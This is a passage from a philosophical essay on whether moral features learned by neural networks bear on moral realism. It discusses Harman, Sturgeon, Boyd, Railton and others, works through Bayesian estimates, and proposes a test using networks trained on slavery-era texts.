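The approval explanation doesn't refute realism. A network trained on old diaries might learn to predict the word "cold" by tracking how much the writers complained, but the writers complained because the weather was cold. Similarly, people might disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong. A realist who wants to use the network as evidence therefore has to show that wrongness helps explain the disapproval.

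### Whether moral facts explain moral judgements

In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Gilbert Harman compares two snap judgements. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees young hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks it is wrong. Explaining the physicist's thought requires mentioning the proton that caused the trail as well as the physicist's training. Harman argues that the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook are enough to explain the other thought. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to explain nothing more.

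Harman considers a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong. But their belief that it is wrong would explain what they did just as well if the belief were false.

A comparison with mathematics doesn't help the realist much either. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Harman thinks nobody needs purely moral assumptions to explain an observation.

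Harman stops short of anti-realism, although this argument is often taken for a defence of it. We can have evidence about the average American even though the average American never explains what any particular American does. Moral facts might similarly be a summary of other facts that we can observe. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman himself holds a view of this kind, in which moral properties reduce to descriptive ones.

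Harman doubts that an act's wrongness plays any part in leading people to judge it wrong. Training a network on those judgements only adds later steps, in which the judgement leads to a label and the label leads to a learned feature. However well the network learns the labels, its success is no evidence about whether wrongness plays a part in the original judgements.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test for whether a fact is relevant to an explanation, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009). If wrongness were irrelevant to our judgement about the cat, we would have made the same judgement even if the act had not been wrong. But for the act not to be wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as petting the cat, the example given in Pomona College's teaching notes *Reply to Harman* (2022). We would not have condemned that, so our judgement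 does depend on whether the act is wrong. Sturgeon concedes that some people would fail this test. Someone who hates children, and assumes that any who are having fun must be up to no good, would condemn them whatever they did.

Harman may instead have been asking whether we would still condemn the children if they burned the cat exactly as before but the act somehow wasn't wrong. Sturgeon grants that we might, but adds that physicists with badly mistaken background theories would also go on "seeing" protons that weren't there. Physics fails this version of the test too, so Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

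Researchers can easily run the first version on a network by changing "set the cat on fire" to "brushed the cat" and checking whether the moral feature's activation falls. It should fall whether the feature tracks wrongness or disapproval. The second version would require removing only the wrongness while leaving the burning cat in the sentence, which no edit to the text could do. Experiments on networks are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute between Harman and Sturgeon.

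Sturgeon's case would be stronger if moral facts also explained events other than moral judgements. Cline lists several proposals, including that honesty creates trust and that racial oppression caused protests in apartheid South Africa. Some critics reply that people trust those they perceive as honest, so the trust is explained by perceived honesty. That reply is less convincing for oppression, because the obvious reason people in South Africa thought there was racial oppression is that there was. Other critics say that only lower-level facts are causes, but the same reasoning would rule out explanations that mention DNA or states of mind.

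Cline's own objection concerns "thick" words such as "cruel" and "oppressive", which seem to both describe and evaluate. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation comes from attitudes that speakers share and is not part of what the words mean. If so, oppression can cause protests without its badness causing anything. A network's feature for cruelty could similarly track something real that helps explain how people behave. An error theorist can accept all of this and still deny that cruelty is wrong.

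### How much a successful feature should change anyone's mind

Let M be moral realism in the strong sense, that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Let E be the finding that a network contains a feature that predicts moral judgements well. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.30 for M. If M is true and people are fairly good judges of right and wrong, a network trained on their judgements will very probably contain such a feature, so P(E | M) might be 0.9. If M is false, people still disapprove of things in fairly regular ways, so P(E | ¬M) might be 0.85. Bayes's theorem then gives

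$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.30}{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.865} \approx 0.31$$

The finding raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.31. The 0.30 is only an illustration, but the change would be small from any starting point because E multiplies the odds by only 1.06. By the same figures, failing to find any such feature would lower the probability to 0.22. Failure would be stronger evidence than success because both sides expect success.

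The next table changes only the second likelihood.

| Chance of the finding if strong realism is false | Probability of strong realism after the finding |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 |

To make realism more likely than not, a finding would need to have a probability below about 0.39 if realism were false. Raising a network's accuracy at predicting people's moral judgements from 90% to 99% wouldn't achieve this, because we should expect the same result if the network were tracking approval.

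More networks wouldn't help much either. Ten independent findings of the original kind would raise the probability to 0.43, and ten networks that learn from much the same text would raise it by less.

A finding would matter here only if the approval explanation made it unlikely. For example, researchers could remove all praise, blame and moral vocabulary from a network's training text, along with any report of how people reacted. If the network still developed one prominent feature that separated the acts people call wrong from the rest, those acts would have something in common besides people's dislike of them, unlike the weeds in a garden. The result would not prove realism, since the shared property might be harm, which people might simply dislike. But it should surprise anyone who thinks that only disapproval unites wrong acts.

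### If wrongness is a natural property

Such a result would be most useful to naturalists, who expect wrong acts to share some property that science can study.

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, proposes a candidate for what goodness is. People need love and friendship, cooperation, some control over their own lives, art, and recreation, among other things. Boyd thinks these goods tend to support one another when balanced, and that customs and institutions such as mutual respect and democracy help keep them together. On this proposal, goodness is the cluster of these goods together with whatever keeps it stable, and an action is good to the extent that it promotes them. Boyd compares balancing the goods to designing a car, where economy, comfort and durability can compete, but a good engineer finds ways to have more of each.

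Boyd's proposal also requires goodness to regulate, at least imperfectly, how people use the word "good", and researchers could look for signs of this in a network. It would fit the proposal if the features that predict "good" mostly respond to friendship, health and freedom, but it would count against it, at least as an account of what the writers of the training text meant by "good", if they mostly respond to whether the person described belongs to the writer's own group.

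Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defends a different identity. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) quotes his definition, on which morality concerns what people would rationally approve of with full and vivid information and with everyone's interests counted equally. Railton thinks we know a fair amount about morality, but that current moralities are wrong in some ways and could be wrong in quite general ways. A network that predicted current moral judgements perfectly would then copy their mistakes, so a network that predicted them less accurately might track rightness better by Railton's standard.

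Sterelny and Fraser (2017) argue in *Evolution and Moral Realism* that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. They think moral thinking evolved partly to track these facts, because people who recognised them could cooperate more successfully and became more attractive partners. On this view, true moral principles belong to sets of norms that would help a group cooperate well and share the benefits. Which norms those are depends on what people are like and how they live, but not on anyone's opinion of the norms.

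Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality. Some norms may just help people coordinate, as dancers do by following the same steps, and others may mark who belongs to a group. They compare moral thinking to traditional astronomy, which guided action well despite badly mistaken beliefs about the sky. If they are right, a network trained on moral text should contain some features that track conditions for cooperation and others that track local custom or group membership. No single failure rate would describe these features well, but researchers could test which were which, because sociologists can study cooperation without first agreeing about ethics.

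Even if a feature tracked cooperation almost perfectly, the naturalist would still have to defend the claim that being good and promoting cooperation are the same property. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that for any natural property, people can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. Naturalists answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. This reply shows that Moore's argument doesn't disprove a proposed identity, without showing that the identity is true.

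An identity can be correct even if nobody thinks about it when making moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes the philosopher David Copp's comparison with dollar bills, which most people recognise at a glance although very few could state what makes a piece of paper a dollar. People, and perhaps networks, might similarly recognise wrong acts without knowing what wrongness is. But people who suspect a forgery can ask an expert on banknotes, and it is much less clear whom they should ask about a suspect moral judgement.

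A further difficulty is that different communities might use "good" for different natural properties. Suppose one community uses the word for whatever helps everyone cooperate, and another for whatever brings honour to the clan. A network trained on either community's judgements could predict them well and contain a feature that tracks a real property. Sharon Street has argued that in cases like this no standard independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose "good" is better.

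Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, notes that Boyd had already accepted that communities could differ in this way. Boyd answered that what each community was talking about would still be independent of its beliefs. Clarke-Doane thinks this may be enough for realism but doesn't settle what to do. Someone who knew exactly what was good in both senses would still have to choose which sense to follow, and a perfect moral feature would leave them with the same choice.

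### Non-naturalists and causally inert facts

Some non-naturalists hold that moral facts cause nothing, so a search that finds only approval would not count against their view. In the calculation, the finding would be equally likely with or without moral facts, so the probability would stay at 0.30.

*Can the empirical sciences contribute to the moral realism/anti-realism debate?* (Pölzler, 2017) describes two defenders of a similar position. David Kaspar holds that moral knowledge is beyond the reach of the sciences. Russ Shafer-Landau argues that ethics is a branch of philosophy, and that no scientist can establish or refute a fundamental philosophical principle by experiment. Both think that testing non-natural facts with methods designed for natural ones begs the question.

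Pölzler denies that science is irrelevant in principle, partly because he thinks philosophers should weigh scientific findings together with all other relevant considerations. A finding could then count against non-naturalism even if it relied on assumptions that non-naturalists reject, as long as those assumptions had better support.

Non-naturalists who think people can work out moral truths by reasoning expect people's judgements to correlate with the moral facts. A network that learns those judgements would then inherit some of the correlation. Similarly, a network trained on answers to arithmetic questions might get most sums right without being in causal contact with numbers. But we would trust the network's arithmetic because we had already checked the sums, and the non-naturalist likewise needs some prior reason to trust people's moral reasoning.

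This protection also means that success cannot support non-naturalism, so non-naturalists need other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral epistemology presents a related objection that we can explain how people acquire moral beliefs, and why moral codes are useful, without supposing that any non-natural facts exist.

### Views on which approval is the right target

Constructivists, who tie moral facts to people's attitudes, may see approval as close to the right target. But most would not count every passing opinion, and might say that an act is wrong if people would condemn it after learning the relevant facts and thinking impartially. Suppose neighbours condemn a man for abandoning his dog, then learn that he was in hospital and had paid someone to feed it. A network that predicts their first reaction is tracking approval, while one that predicts their view after they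 learn the facts is closer to tracking wrongness.

In principle, this gives constructivists a usable shifted test. Researchers could record people's judgements, give them relevant facts and time to discuss the case, and record their judgements again. They could then train a feature on the first set of judgements and test it on the second. The constructivist would still have to say which facts are relevant and how long people need to think. Failing the test would count as mistracking and passing it as success, but neither result would support realism in the strong sense.

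Expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, also expect networks to predict moral judgements well, because a feature for disapproval would help to predict when people express it. Sinclair (2012) argues that an expressivist can accept moral explanations without treating them as second-rate, so we can't use such explanations to decide between expressivism and its rivals. For example, a speaker who says a man lost his friends because he was selfish may be describing what caused the loss while also expressing disapproval.

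Error theorists can compare moral features to features for fiction. A probe could separate true statements about Frodo from false ones even though Frodo doesn't exist, so a moral feature could be predictive even if nothing is morally wrong. The comparison shows that a predictive feature need not track anything real, but it isn't evidence that morality is a fiction. Writers know they made their characters up, whereas most people who condemn murder think they are saying something true.

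Astrology is a closer comparison, because believers take it to be true. But we can reject astrology without relying on the success of a star-sign feature, by comparing birth dates with personalities and checking whether the predictions come true. The error theorist also needs a separate reason to think that nothing is morally wrong, such as Harman's argument that moral facts explain nothing.

Some sceptics compare moral belief to belief in watchful gods, which may have persisted because it made people cooperate, whether or not the gods existed. Sterelny and Fraser think this comparison is poor. Fear of a watchful god encourages cooperation only while people believe the god is there, but people who learn that honesty helps them cooperate still have good reason to be honest. An error theorist can reply that a useful practice might still rest on false beliefs about what makes honesty right.

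### Whether a shortcut presupposes a standard

A realist's best reply is that nobody can identify a shortcut without knowing the right answer. We call grass a spurious cue for cows because we know what a cow is. When critics objected to Delphi's verdict on genocide, they assumed that genocide is wrong. Anyone who argues that moral features often fail is therefore relying on some moral claims being true, and can't use those failures to argue that none are.

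This is a good answer to the anti-realist's quick argument. An error theorist, in particular, cannot say that Delphi gave the wrong answer about genocide, because error theory holds that no answer that calls an act wrong is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. They argue that people who think their moral views are justified, and that a justified view must be sensitive to the truth, are committed to thinking that the moral facts partly explain why they hold those views.

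But a standard can be shared without being independent of what people think. A network that learned to predict offside decisions in football from the crowd's groans would be taking a shortcut, because the decision is supposed to depend on where the players are standing. Everyone could agree that the network had failed, even though people invented the offside rule and could abolish it. Critics of Delphi might similarly be measuring it against rules that people share, or against what people would say after a moment's thought. Chatbots that contradict themselves when someone rewords a question fail by a still weaker standard, that of consistency alone.

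The realist also needs the standard to be more than the judgements the network learned. Doctors had other ways to diagnose pneumonia, but ethics has no agreed check of this kind. People can compare a verdict with other verdicts or with a general principle, but they accepted the principle partly because it fitted their verdicts.

Boyd replies that science also works by adjusting theories and observations to fit one another. Physicists rely on theory to design their instruments and interpret the results, and this leads to knowledge because their background theories are close enough to the truth. Moral inquiry could work in the same way if people started with roughly correct moral beliefs. Boyd admits that most people have probably believed that morality comes from God, which on Boyd's account is a serious mistake. But biologists before Darwin thought God had designed every animal, and they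 still learned a great deal of anatomy.

The comparison works only if people's early moral beliefs were roughly right. Boyd's evidence is that people have come to understand human needs better, which is plausible. But this supports the reliability of moral beliefs only for someone who already accepts that goodness consists in meeting those needs. An anti-realist can accept all the psychology and reject that account of goodness. So the realist's reply defeats an argument against realism, but it doesn't provide the independent check that an argument for realism would need.

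### Slavery as a shifted test

People in the past may have approved of practices that were wrong. For much of history, many people accepted slavery, which nearly everyone now thinks was wrong. Realists have used this change as evidence for their view. *Moral Explanations* gives "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as an example of a moral explanation in history.

The Pomona notes quote a more specific claim from Sturgeon. Slavery was very old, but widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon thought this was partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. Even if that comparison is right, greater suffering could explain the opposition without any further fact about wrongness. Sturgeon would answer that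 the suffering is part of what made slavery worse, which brings back the original dispute with Harman.

Boyd suggests that people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after learning from the first democracies. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, believes the history of abolition shows that moral progress is far from inevitable. If opposition to slavery depended on a few lucky events, it is harder to argue that people were bound to recognize that slavery was wrong. But scientific discoveries also depend on luck and money, and people don't usually conclude from this that the things discovered are unreal.

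Researchers could run a more controlled test by training a network only on texts from a time and place where most writers accepted slavery. They would find a moral feature using other acts, such as theft and kindness, and then check how it responded to descriptions of slavery. The feature should respond to slavery as it does to acceptable acts if it tracks the approval of the time, and as it does to theft if it tracks wrongness.

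The result is hard to score. Suppose the feature classifies slavery as wrong in 80 of 100 descriptions. It is 80% accurate by the modern view of slavery and 20% accurate by a slaveholder's. The network's activity is the same in both cases, so the researchers have to decide for themselves whether slavery was wrong in order to score it.

They would easily agree on the modern verdict, but their agreement is one more human judgement and would not commit them to strong realism. A constructivist can say that slaveholders would have condemned slavery if they had considered everyone's interests impartially, and an expressivist can condemn it without reservation. An error theorist may hate slavery as much as anyone but cannot accept the scoring as a measure of moral truth.

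If the feature classified slavery as acceptable, that would be good evidence that it tracked the opinions of its period. A realist could reply that slaveholders and their friends had written too much of the text, and Railton's view already allows for moralities with large mistakes. If the feature classified slavery as wrong, the researchers would first have to check whether it had learned this from a minority of writers, such as abolitionists or people who had escaped slavery. It might also have combined most writers' beliefs that taking what belongs to someone else is wrong and that people's work is their own. That would show that the writers' opinions were inconsistent, which a critic could have pointed out at the time.

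Suppose the researchers ruled out the abolitionist writers as the explanation, and the feature still condemned slavery and several other practices that later generations rejected. This would be surprising if the feature tracked only the approval of its time, but much less surprising to a constructivist. Strong realism starts with a probability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.70 can be split equally between constructivism and views that expect the feature to follow current approval. If the result has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under these three views, strong realism rises to 0.46, constructivism rises from 0.35 to 0.48, and the remaining views fall from 0.35 to 0.06. The result would be strong evidence against the simplest form of the approval explanation, but it would hardly help anyone decide whether the feature tracks a moral fact that nobody's attitudes created or the judgement that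 people would reach if they thought about slavery properly.
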